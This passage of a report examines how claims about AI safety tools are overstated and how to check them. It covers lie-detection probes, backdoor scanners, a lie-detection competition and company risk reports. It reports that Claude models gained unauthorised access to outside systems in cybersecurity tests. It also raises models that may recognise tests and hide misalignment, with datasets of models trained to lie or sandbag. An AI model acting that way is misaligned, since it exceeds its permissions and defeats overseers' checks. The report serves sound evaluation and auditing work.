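The order binds only Workado, a commercial seller, and the FTC did not discuss free software in its announcements or analysis. The underlying law covers deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", so being free does not necessarily exempt a tool. If a company gave away a guardrail to attract customers to a paid service, a false claim about the guardrail could plausibly fall under the same law. A university group with an over-optimistic README is a much less likely target, because it sells nothing and the FTC's authority over corporations mostly covers those that operate for profit.

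In the Workado case, the FTC acted against the company that sold access to the detector, not against the developers who had put the underlying model online. Those developers had tested the model on non-academic text and recorded the poor result. For most open-source safety tools, pressure to correct an exaggerated claim will therefore have to come from reviewers and users rather than a regulator.

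### Interpretability papers and the strength of their verbs

Researchers with nothing to sell can also describe a result in stronger terms than their method supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens in *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their February 2026 pilot study graded 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models. Each claim received one grade for its method and another for its wording, on a scale with three levels:

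1. **Association.** One thing predicts another, as when a probe predicts a text's sentiment from a model's activations.
2. **Intervention.** Changing one thing changes another, as when researchers alter an activation and the output changes.
3. **Counterfactual.** A particular output would have been different if something inside the model had been different. The study also put claims of necessity or uniqueness here, such as having found "the circuit" behind a behaviour.

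A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher level than its method. For example, the study's rules put "the model encodes sentiment" on the third level, so a paper that supported this sentence with a probe had a gap of two levels.

Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading in an interactive session with human oversight. It found gaps in 99 of the 185 claims with valid scores (53.5%, 95% interval 44% to 63%). Of these, 23 were two levels wide. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then graded the same claims with a fixed prompt.

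| Annotator | Share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, main grading | 53.5% |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, fixed prompt | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |

The highest rate is almost twice the lowest, and Opus 4.5's rate differed by 11.6 percentage points between the two set-ups. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for both the level of the wording and the size of the gap. They had decided in advance that alpha should exceed 0.6 for both levels, but it did so only for the level of the method. For 47.8% of the claims, all seven models agreed on whether a gap existed.

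"About half" is therefore a rough estimate, although even the most lenient model found a gap in a third of the claims. The models all followed the same grading rules, so their agreement doesn't show that the rules are right. The rules also conflict with the paper's own checklist for researchers. They treat "encodes" as a third-level word, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. By the checklist's standard, a probe result described with "encodes" has no gap.

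The team checked only 43 claims by hand against the original papers. Of these, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in a paper the claim appeared. The 50 papers were not a random sample, and they covered interpretability in general rather than safety tools.

Joshi and colleagues warn against using the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The study measured what a reader could take from the wording, and several groups later replicated the results of one paper whose language was stronger than its method supported. They cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues, on probes for monitoring models in production, as a good example. It says that probes "may be promising" and also that they "fail to generalise", and both statements match what its tests could show.

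### Evidence and conjecture about the causes

In their interpretability study, Joshi and colleagues found gaps in 53.3% of claims from abstracts and 52.9% of claims from elsewhere in the papers. This gives little support to the idea that authors overclaim because an abstract has no room for every condition. Only 51 claims came from outside the abstracts, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but authors evidently use strong wording even when they have room to qualify it.

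Joshi and colleagues put more weight on how researchers in the field usually word their claims. Many say that a model "encodes" something when they mean only that a probe can read it. The gap rates for different kinds of paper fit this explanation. Papers that searched for the circuit behind a behaviour had an average gap rate of 64%, compared with 35% for applied papers, which tend to report how well a system performed. However, there were only seven applied papers.

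Names may have a similar effect. A tool's name appears in every version of a claim and leaves no room for a caveat. Researchers call probes they trained on lies "deception probes", and the name "AI Content Detector" suggests that the tool works before the reader reaches any figure. The study offers a little evidence about conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may just be a name for whatever the researchers found. Twelve of the 99 gaps rested entirely on such phrases, and ignoring these phrases lowers the overall rate to 47.0%. It is still unknown whether a safety tool's name makes users trust it more.

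Three other explanations are plausible but remain conjecture. One is that developers list planned features as if they already existed. A README often serves as both a description and a plan, so it might list Llama, Qwen and Gemma as supported by a scanner when the developers have written the code for Gemma but never checked the threshold on a Gemma model. The change from "laying the groundwork for" to "highlighting" on Microsoft's site isn't an example of this, because Microsoft's researchers had already built and tested a scanner.

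People may also mistake passing software tests for proof that a detector works. Many open-source projects run automated tests after every change and display a "tests passing" badge. Such a test might check that a lie detector returns a score between 0 and 1, but a program that picked scores at random would pass it too. A test that checked only whether the program ran would also have missed the threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found in an earlier probe's code. A project can include labelled lies and honest answers in its automated tests, but the badge looks the same whether it does or not.

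Finally, researchers may overclaim because conferences, employers and journalists reward novelty. "The first tool to detect deception" attracts more attention than "a probe that detects instructed lies in two models", and Kou and colleagues argue that nobody holds researchers to account when a method falls short. The lower gap rate in applied papers fits this explanation and the one from habits of speech equally well. Grading replication studies by the same rules would help separate them, because these studies use the field's vocabulary but have much less novelty to advertise.

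## How reviewers and users can check a tool

If a tool's code and weights are public, a reviewer or user can test its advertised capability without the developers' help. For example, a hypothetical lie detector is described in its README as reading a model's activations, supporting Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and providing "95% accurate deception detection". A results file in the repository covers 40 answers from one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, of which 20 are lies the model was told to tell and 20 are honest. The tool correctly labelled 19 of the lies and 19 of the honest answers, or 38 of the 40.

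The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive. Skipping one can change what the later ones measure.

| Step | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite the claim as a testable sentence | What would count as a failure | Whether the claim is true |
| 2. Find the evidence for each README claim | Which claims someone has tested | Whether the tests were sound |
| 3. Run the code from a clean install | The release is complete enough to use | Whether the output is right |
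| 4. Confirm that the advertised method is what runs | The scores come from that method | How well the method works |
| 5. Reproduce the headline figure | The figure follows from the public code and data | Whether it holds for any other case |
| 6. Test new kinds of case and clean controls | How far the claim extends, and its cost in false alarms | Cases unlike any in the test |
| 7. Compare with a baseline | Whether the tool beats something simpler | Whether either is good enough |
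| 8. Report the threshold, counts and intervals | What others need to repeat the test | Performance after the model or traffic changes |

### From slogan to testable sentence

No test could contradict the claim "95% accurate deception detection" because it leaves out the model, the kind of deception and the threshold. If the tool failed on one model, for example, its developers could reply that they had meant another. A testable version specifies all three: "When this Llama model answers short factual questions, with or without an instruction to lie, the tool at a threshold of 0.5 labels 95% of answers correctly."

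Splitting accuracy into recall and the false positive rate is better still. The invented tool caught 95% of the lies and flagged 5% of the honest answers. At that rate, a service producing 100,000 honest answers a day would get about 5,000 false alarms.

Anyone checking a tool should write down what an ordinary reader would take from its README, such as "the tool catches 95% of lies by any Llama, Qwen or Gemma model". Many users will rely on that broad claim, even though the developers have evidence only for a narrower one.

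### Evidence for each README claim

Reviewers and users can then list the README's factual claims and look for the file, experiment or paper behind each. In the invented repository, the 95% figure comes from the results file. The only basis for the claim of Qwen and Gemma support is two entries in a settings file, so there are no test cases for those models. The claim about activations is based on code that someone still has to run.

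READMEs seem to be fairly accurate about simple things. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked whether the files and folders named in READMEs existed. Only 521 of the 3,346 open-source projects in the sample had a README that named any. An automated search failed to find 12.2% of the 1,857 paths, but a manual review of 120 of these apparent errors found that only 29% were real. Many of the others were paths in the user's own project. The estimated error rate is therefore 3.5%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 4.6%.

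The study did not examine performance claims, and a path is much easier to check than an accuracy figure. It did find more errors in rules about which parts of the code may use which others, which developers rarely test. These rules appear in some projects' instruction files for AI coding agents. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were already broken, usually by older code, on the day they were written. Several described the design a team wanted rather than the one it had. A README that lists untested models as supported contains the same kind of mistake.

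Software can do part of this work. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that runs whenever developers change their code and compares the documentation with the code and with outside facts, such as the features of another package. On 6,000 recent changes to six popular projects, including Linux, it found 244 real errors, and 75% of its alarms were correct. The team reported 66 errors to the projects' developers, who have confirmed 44 so far. Baek and colleagues did not measure recall, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that a README is accurate. The tool also checks only for errors that a change introduces, so it would miss a performance claim that had been wrong from the start.

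### Running the code from a clean install

A clean install means following the README on a machine that has none of the tool's files or libraries. It reveals whether the developers forgot to release something that was already on their own computers.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, did this for 31 benchmarks of language model safety published between November 2022 and November 2024. They covered jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. Benchmarks are not detectors, but the obstacles to running someone else's research code are probably similar. Two doctoral researchers tried each repository independently, with a limit of four hours and a server with four A100 graphics processors. The study counted the better of the two results. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

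| Outcome | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 (39%) |
| Ran after changes | 9 (29%) |
| Did not run | 3 (10%) |
| No public code to run | 7 (23%) |

The abstract says that "only 39% of benchmark repositories can run without modification", but 39% is the share of all 31 papers, including seven without code. Of the 24 repositories with code, half ran unmodified, nine ran after modifications, and three never ran. The paper also says that 61% of the repositories need modifications before they can run, but this figure includes the seven papers without code and the three repositories that never ran. The study's point about poor code still holds, but its headline figure, like any tool's, needs to be reworded to match what was measured.

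Only five of the 24 repositories had a flawless installation guide. Another four guides worked but left out version numbers, 14 had problems, and one repository had no useful guide. The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the tester's machine. Even when the code ran, debugging and running it took about two hours on average. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in runnability over time, but each half-year had only two to 16 benchmarks, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

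A tool can fail to install even if its method is sound. If testers fix the problem in different ways, such as installing an older library or rewriting part of the code, their results may differ for reasons they don't notice. They should therefore publish every change they make.

Running a tool's code is a better check than relying on its developers' reputation. Benchmarks by prominent researchers gained citations faster (a rank correlation of 0.71 with the most prominent author's h-index, a measure of citation record), but that h-index had no significant correlation with code quality.

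### Confirming that the advertised method is what runs

A program can produce plausible scores without using its advertised method. Suppose the invented detector loads its probe from a file and, if the file is missing, searches the prompt for the word "pretend" instead. If all 20 instructions to lie contain that word and none of the other prompts do, the word search will label all 40 answers correctly. Someone who checked only the headline figure would think they had confirmed it, even though the probe never ran.

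Three quick tests can expose such a placeholder:

- **Remove the probe file.** The program should stop with an error rather than carry on.
- **Replace the activations with random numbers and keep the text the same.** If the scores don't change, the tool isn't using the activations.
- **Move the suspicious word.** Delete "pretend" from prompts that ask for lies and add it to harmless ones. If the alarms follow the word, the tool is matching keywords.

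A tool that passes may still differ from its description in subtler ways. The probe that Cooney and colleagues rebuilt was a real probe, but its code did not set the threshold the way the paper described.

Language models can search for such discrepancies. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A conflict occurs when the paper and the code describe different things, as with that threshold. A code omission is something described in the paper but missing from the code, and a paper omission is something important that the code does but the paper never mentions. The usual approach gives one model both the paper and the code. The model tends to take claims from the paper and look for matching code, so it easily misses anything that appears only in the code. A multi-agent system can also work in the other direction, with one agent picking out notable parts of the code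 and another looking for them in the paper.

SciCoQA is a collection of known discrepancies between real research papers and their code. An earlier study found that the best single models caught only 46% of them. Liu and colleagues' own comparison, with GPT-5.4, gave these results:

| Approach | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents, searching in both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |

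The percentages are consistent with a set of 92 discrepancies, of which the single agent found 54 and made five false reports, while the group found 69 and made 24 false reports. In some false reports, an agent read too much into a general statement in the paper and then objected that the code did something else. Others concerned trivial code that no paper needs to mention, such as code that sets up the computing environment. Dude, the full system, lets the agents clarify what the paper says and filters out trivial code. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 22.8% in recall and 9.0% in precision over the methods they compared it with.

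Another language model checked whether each report matched a known discrepancy, and the scores excluded genuine discrepancies missing from the collection, so the precision figures are approximate. They are still high enough to make a reported discrepancy worth checking by hand. A report that lists no discrepancies is less informative, because the single agent missed about four in ten known discrepancies and the group missed a quarter. Even perfect agreement between a paper and its code would not show that the method detects lies.

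### What 38 correct answers out of 40 support

When a tester reruns the original 40 cases through the same version at the same threshold, the result should again be 38. A different result suggests that the data, the model or the settings differ from those the developers used. A match confirms where the figure came from but adds no evidence about accuracy, because the test reuses the same cases.

If a tool labels 38 of 40 answers correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 84% to 99%. It may therefore mislabel anywhere from one in a hundred to one in six similar answers. With 380 correct labels out of 400, the interval would narrow to between 92% and 97%.

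If the tool's true accuracy is 95%, a tester who collects 40 fresh answers of the same kind can expect it to get about 38 right, and at least 36 right about 95% of the time. A result of 35 or fewer would therefore be a reason to doubt the claim, but 36 would not.

The interval applies only to similar answers from the same Llama model. The tool's performance on Qwen, Gemma and every other model is unknown. The 40 answers also provide no evidence about lies that the Llama model tells without being instructed to.

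### New kinds of lie and clean controls

To test the broader claim, a user needs lies that the developers did not choose, preferably of the kind the user is worried about. Users without their own examples can use the 28 sets released by the research group EleutherAI, which contain 6,168 examples in total and cover factual lies, denials of knowledge, secret keeping and sandbagging, among other things. The tester should first check whether the tool's developers trained on any of the same material, and should keep the results for each kind of lie separate. A tool that catches 40 of 50 lies of one kind has a recall of 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%.

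Clean controls are harmless cases that should raise no alarm. They should come from the user's own traffic, and should include awkward material such as fiction, role-play and honest admissions of ignorance. The number needed depends on the false positive rate that the user wants to rule out. For a one-sided 95% upper bound below 1%, the minimum is:

| False alarms in the test | Clean cases needed |
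|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

About 300 clean cases without an alarm therefore support a claim that the false positive rate is below 1%. The 20 honest answers in the invented results file are far too few to support that claim. One of them raised an alarm, which puts the upper bound on the false positive rate at 22%. With no alarms, the upper bound would still have been 14%.

A tool that meets the 1% standard can also easily fail a 300-case test by bad luck. If its true false positive rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through all 300 cases without a false alarm. Testers who expect an occasional false alarm should plan a larger test from the start rather than keep adding cases until the result looks good, because the bounds in the table assume a sample size fixed in advance.

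### What access, data and compute add

Someone who checks a model for lies, rather than checking a finished tool, has to decide what to ask for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* measures how far access to a model's internals, labelled examples and computing power can replace one another. In its lie-detection case, simulated auditors trained a small neural network for each of four open-weight models to recognise lies told under instruction. The researchers varied three things:

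- **Access.** The network always received the user's question and the model's reply, but never the system prompt. More access added the probabilities of the words, then the activations of the layer nearest the output, and then those of deeper layers.
- **Data.** The auditor had between 100 and 3,000 labelled transcripts.
- **Compute.** The network had between 1,200 and 30,000 adjustable parameters.

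Access to one layer made the biggest difference, as these average AUROCs show. The first figure is approximate.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with one layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no layers and 3,000 transcripts. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

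How much auditors gain from fuller access depends on the model. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so full access helped much more on Mistral. The AUROC for Mistral also kept improving with deeper layers, unlike for the other models. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

The extra resources helped much less on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds. It was close to 0.5 for Llama and Mistral when the model chose a different answer under pressure to avoid harm. Once the auditor could see a hidden layer, adding more transcripts of the original kind lowered the AUROC on new lies by an average of 0.015 to 0.028. A larger network raised it by 0.03.

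The study suggests that part of the gain from the first layer may come from recognising the system prompt's instruction rather than the lie, because the activations may carry traces of that instruction, as in the sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues. This casts some doubt on the value of access. The study's contour plots also show the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results. An auditor who already has one layer and a few hundred transcripts would probably gain more from transcripts with new kinds of lie than from deeper access.

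### Baselines and the final report

A specialised tool should do better than a simpler alternative on the same cases. For a lie detector, the obvious alternative is to ask a capable language model whether the transcript contains a lie. Hopkins and colleagues found that this often worked better than their fine-tuned detectors on unfamiliar lies. The comparison should be case by case. Suppose a tool labels 38 of 40 answers correctly and the baseline labels 36, and they disagree on only four, with the tool right on three. Four coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time, so the lead is very weak evidence that the tool is better.

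A baseline can also show that a test is measuring something other than lying. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly in repeated trials and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie only for the questions that Gemma could answer. Three language models acting as judges had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, above the 0.5 expected by chance, even though the lies and the true replies had identical wording.

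The judges probably used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Even a smaller model's ability to answer the question, in this case Qwen 3.5 9B's, predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. This shortcut works when the judge and the suspect have similar knowledge. It would fail if developers had removed some of the suspect's knowledge, or if the suspect knew much more than the judge. Testers can measure how much of a detector's success depends on this shortcut by including identically worded replies, some true and some false.

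The final report should let a reader repeat the test and see its limits. For the invented tool, an honest report could read: "Version 1.2, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 19 of 20 instructed lies by one 8B Llama model (95% interval 76% to 99%) and 1 of 20 honest answers (1% to 24%). We have not tested other models or other kinds of lie." This is less impressive than "95% accurate", but it lets a user decide which further tests to run.

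### Aletheia's Quest

Few users have the resources to build a large set of new lies. The most ambitious attempt to build one for everyone is *Aletheia's Quest*, a lie-detection competition held in the summer of 2026. The research group Cadenza Labs ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that gives researchers remote access to the internals of large models. Schmidt Sciences funded it, and the prizes totaled $50,000.

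The competition separated the people who made the lies from those who tried to detect them. Nine independent teams produced the datasets. The call for proposals, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), offered each selected team a $10,000 stipend and another $15,000 for delivering what it had agreed to. Applicants had to explain how they would verify their labels and why the lies would be difficult for current detectors to catch. They also had to keep their datasets private until the competition ended. The competition used the definition of a lie from Liars' Bench.

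Entrants to the competition submitted their code, and the organisers ran it on held-out datasets and ranked the detectors by average AUROC. As with TrojAI, which withheld its test models, entrants could not study the final cases by hand. Detectors in one track had access to the suspect model's internals, while those in the other could only read the conversation and question the suspect. Both tracks supplied a small trusted model as a judge. Detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 transcripts.

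Before the final test, entrants could submit as often as every 30 minutes to a public leaderboard that used two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. EleutherAI, which competed and led for most of the month, considers Iris too easy. The organisers' simplest baseline, a language model judge, had an average AUROC of 0.961 on Iris but only 0.53 to 0.61 on Notus. By the last day, the leading team had reached about 0.97 with access to model internals and 0.95 without.

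The leaderboard also showed why someone has to check what each entry runs. In the first week, one team's entry scored a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for EleutherAI's. The organisers later disqualified the higher-scoring entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed, which nobody could have detected from the score.

The final test described by Al Zami and colleagues had ten datasets, built from prompted liars and from models trained to lie, and 30 published entries. They recalculated the ranking over the eight datasets they could read. The best entry with access to internals averaged 0.868, well below the 0.97 on the validation sets. The two figures may belong to different teams, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much performance depended on familiar data. The winning method asked the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

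Performance varied widely between datasets. On seven of the eight, the best entry scored between 0.865 and 0.992. On the eighth, which used Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which players bluff about their roles, the best of 30 entries scored 0.610. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions in the activations on that dataset, and 2.5% of them exceeded 0.625, which is higher than the best entry's score.

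A standard probe trained only on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions did surprisingly well, averaging 0.784. Only four of the 30 entries did better. One of the team's own detectors would have ranked third with the suspect's written reasoning included and 11th without it, so anyone who repeats these tests will need to know such settings as well as the method's name.

Some competition entrants have made it possible to check their tools. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* is the exact file the team submitted. It comes with its threshold and a digital fingerprint that lets users confirm they have the same copy. The model card also lists which layer of which model the probe reads. The competition rules require every entry to be public under a licence that allows reuse.

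This is strong evidence by the standards of lie detection, because independent teams chose the cases and the organisers ran the code. It approaches level 5 on the six-level scheme, but it has two important limits. First, ranking by AUROC doesn't test the detectors' thresholds. Second, the detectors with access to internals may have read the wrong activations. Several suspects were ordinary Qwen models with an added set of weights that made them lie. The organisers fixed a fault in their software four days before the deadline, and Al Zami and colleagues could not establish whether the official runs had applied those weights. If the runs hadn't, the entrants' detectors read activations from a model without the weights that made it lie, and the comparison with the standard probe was unfair to the entrants.

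### Where to start with an hour to spare

Before installing a tool, a user short of time should first look for the results behind its headline figure and check which models the developers tested, what kind of bad cases they used and how many harmless ones they included. If neither the repository nor the paper gives these details, the claim is untested as far as the user can tell. For the invented README, this search takes a few minutes and shows that the 95% is based on 40 answers from one model.

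If the tool installs easily, the user can next try it on 20 harmless messages from their own work. It takes about 300 such messages to support a claim that the false positive rate is below 1%, but far fewer can cast doubt on it. If the true rate were 1%, two or more false alarms among 20 independent messages would occur less than 2% of the time. If there is time left, the user can test the tool and an ordinary language model on the same ten bad cases of the kind that matters most. A tool that misses most of them, or catches no more than the language model does, probably isn't worth testing further for that purpose. A tool that does well still needs the full procedure before anyone lets it block messages or approve a release.

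## Effects on decisions and on the field's credibility

An unsupported claim about a safety tool does damage when someone relies on the claim. A user might deploy a model because a scan found no problems, or a company might count a weak detector as a safeguard. A lawmaker might hear that a problem is solved, and funders might move on to other problems. These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

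| Route to harm | Documented | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trusts a clean scan | An AI company's incomplete search missed a security incident | That an open-source scanner led a user to deploy a backdoored model |
| A company counts a weak detector as a safeguard | Outside reviewers judged one company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested | That serious harm followed |
| A lawmaker hears that a problem is solved | An investor wrongly told US and UK politicians so | That this changed a law |
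| Funders and researchers leave a problem | Researchers spent time untangling a misdescribed result | That overclaiming drew money or people away |

### When a scan comes back clean

How far a clean scan should reassure a user depends on the scanner's recall for the kind of backdoor the model might have. If a share π of models have a backdoor, the scanner has recall *R* and it raises no false alarms, the chance that a model has a backdoor despite a clean result is

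π(1 − *R*) / (π(1 − *R*) + 1 − π)

Suppose 1% of the models on a public site had backdoors. With the 88% recall that Microsoft's scanner had on its own test models, a clean result would lower the risk from 1% to 0.12%. If the scanner's recall on some other kind of backdoor were 10%, a clean result would lower the risk only to 0.9%, but the user would see the same message.

A weak scanner that lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.9% is still slightly useful, so it does harm only if it changes what else the user does. If ten of 1,000 models have a backdoor, a manual review that catches half of them leaves five. If users run the weak scanner and skip the review, nine remain. If they do both, and the two methods miss backdoors independently, four or five remain.

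A case of this kind would be hard to document, because the user would have to discover the backdoor that the scanner missed. The closest documented failure occurred when Anthropic searched its own records, though no open-source tool was involved. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent's search to save time, and the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and found that it contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.

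The scan had covered the wrong set of transcripts, and measuring the detector's recall would not have revealed the mistake. Because of the mistake, Anthropic could not have told the fourth victim about the incident before August.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding all four is reassuring, but it shows only, with 95% confidence, that the search's recall for such incidents is above 47%. That figure assumes the incidents are independent, which they may not be, because all four happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner.

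### Detectors inside a larger safety argument

A large company is unlikely to base a decision on one detector, so a weak one is more likely to do harm by making a larger argument look stronger than it is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combined eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It claimed, for example, that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. It also claimed that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about is "very unlikely".

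Anthropic supported "very unlikely" with four more modest findings. Experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment assessment each led it to judge such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each led it to judge it "somewhat unlikely". Several modest findings can support a stronger one, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two assessments would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss it 4% of the time, but if both fail whenever the model recognises a test, that figure rises to 20% and the second assessment adds nothing. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

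In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

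If the risk rating is low because the models have limited capabilities, it stops being valid as the models improve, even if every detector works as well as before. A company that attributed the low rating to its detectors instead would have no reason to revisit the decision.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and because of these they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring. METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

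Anthropic had already become less confident. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after its previous report. It also revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. An assessment made during those months would have relied on a safeguard that was not fully in place, however well the classifiers had scored in tests.

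METR has made the same distinction between a true conclusion and a supported one in its reviews of another risk, that AI will automate research dangerously fast. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low" in its February 2026 report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

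METR had extensive access to non-public data for the August review, but outsiders have much less information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check how well the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

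Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. As with "95% accurate deception detection", nobody has specified in advance what result would prove a claim of "low risk" wrong.

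### The claim that the "black box" was solved

The best-documented case of an unsupported claim reaching lawmakers concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The claim overstated the results of the whole research field, not those of one tool.

In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The firm noted that advocates of AI safety rules often call models "black boxes" because nobody can follow the logic behind their answers, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. It made the same claim in a letter to the US president. The signatories included the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta.

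Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, took the claim to the US Senate in December 2023. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, argued against restrictions on open-source AI in three steps:

1. Open-source software is safe because thousands or even millions of people can read the code and find its flaws.
2. This scrutiny makes heavy regulation unnecessary.
3. Critics object that AI models are black boxes, but "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

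The argument depends on the third step. People write source code that other people can read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training. Publishing the weights lets outsiders run and test the model, but it doesn't show them what the numbers do. If the black box problem remains, the argument from many readers is much weaker for AI models. Casado did not name any of the advances, although the same statement called for decisions based on "factual, data-driven analysis".

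Researchers who study the inside of models rejected the claim. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of an online companion to a book co-written by the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, collects their replies. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Casado later admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he "hadn't proofread" the letter. The companion's writers knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. They oppose the firm's position on AI, but the wording of the claim is on public record.

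A demonstration from late 2024, described in the same companion, suggests how far the research was from supporting the firm's claim, made to two governments a year earlier, that the general problem was solved. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. Some of the model's most active components usually respond to dates, the 9/11 attacks or Bible verses, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the components for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded this as the first time he had seen anyone debug a language model's reasoning directly, though it explained only one mistake in one small model.

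The effect on policy is unproven. Casado was one of many participants at the Senate forum. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, the others included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's risks, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about them for much longer. In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report in February. UK Parliament's public summary of the inquiry, *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), still mentions the worry that people are building machines that "will exceed our understanding and control". The firm's evidence evidently didn't end the debate on this question, but it may still have softened a recommendation or swayed a vote.

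Labels on individual safety tools would not have prevented this episode, because the firm cited no tool or paper. A committee's staff might have prevented it by asking which result solved the problem and on which models.

### Whether overclaiming drives researchers away

Funders and researchers might leave a problem if they believe it is solved, but this is hard to test. Yudkowsky and his co-writers guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money as work on making AI more capable. Even if that is right, the field could be small for reasons unrelated to exaggerated success. A fair test would measure how grants and papers on a topic changed after a prominent claim of success, and compare that with the change on similar topics where nobody had made such a claim.

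Bold results can also attract researchers. Since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported high scores for their deception probe, many groups have rebuilt it, tried to improve it or looked for its weaknesses. Some of that work went into problems that better reporting would have prevented. For example, Cooney and colleagues found that the probe's threshold did not match the paper's description. The documented harm in this case is wasted time.

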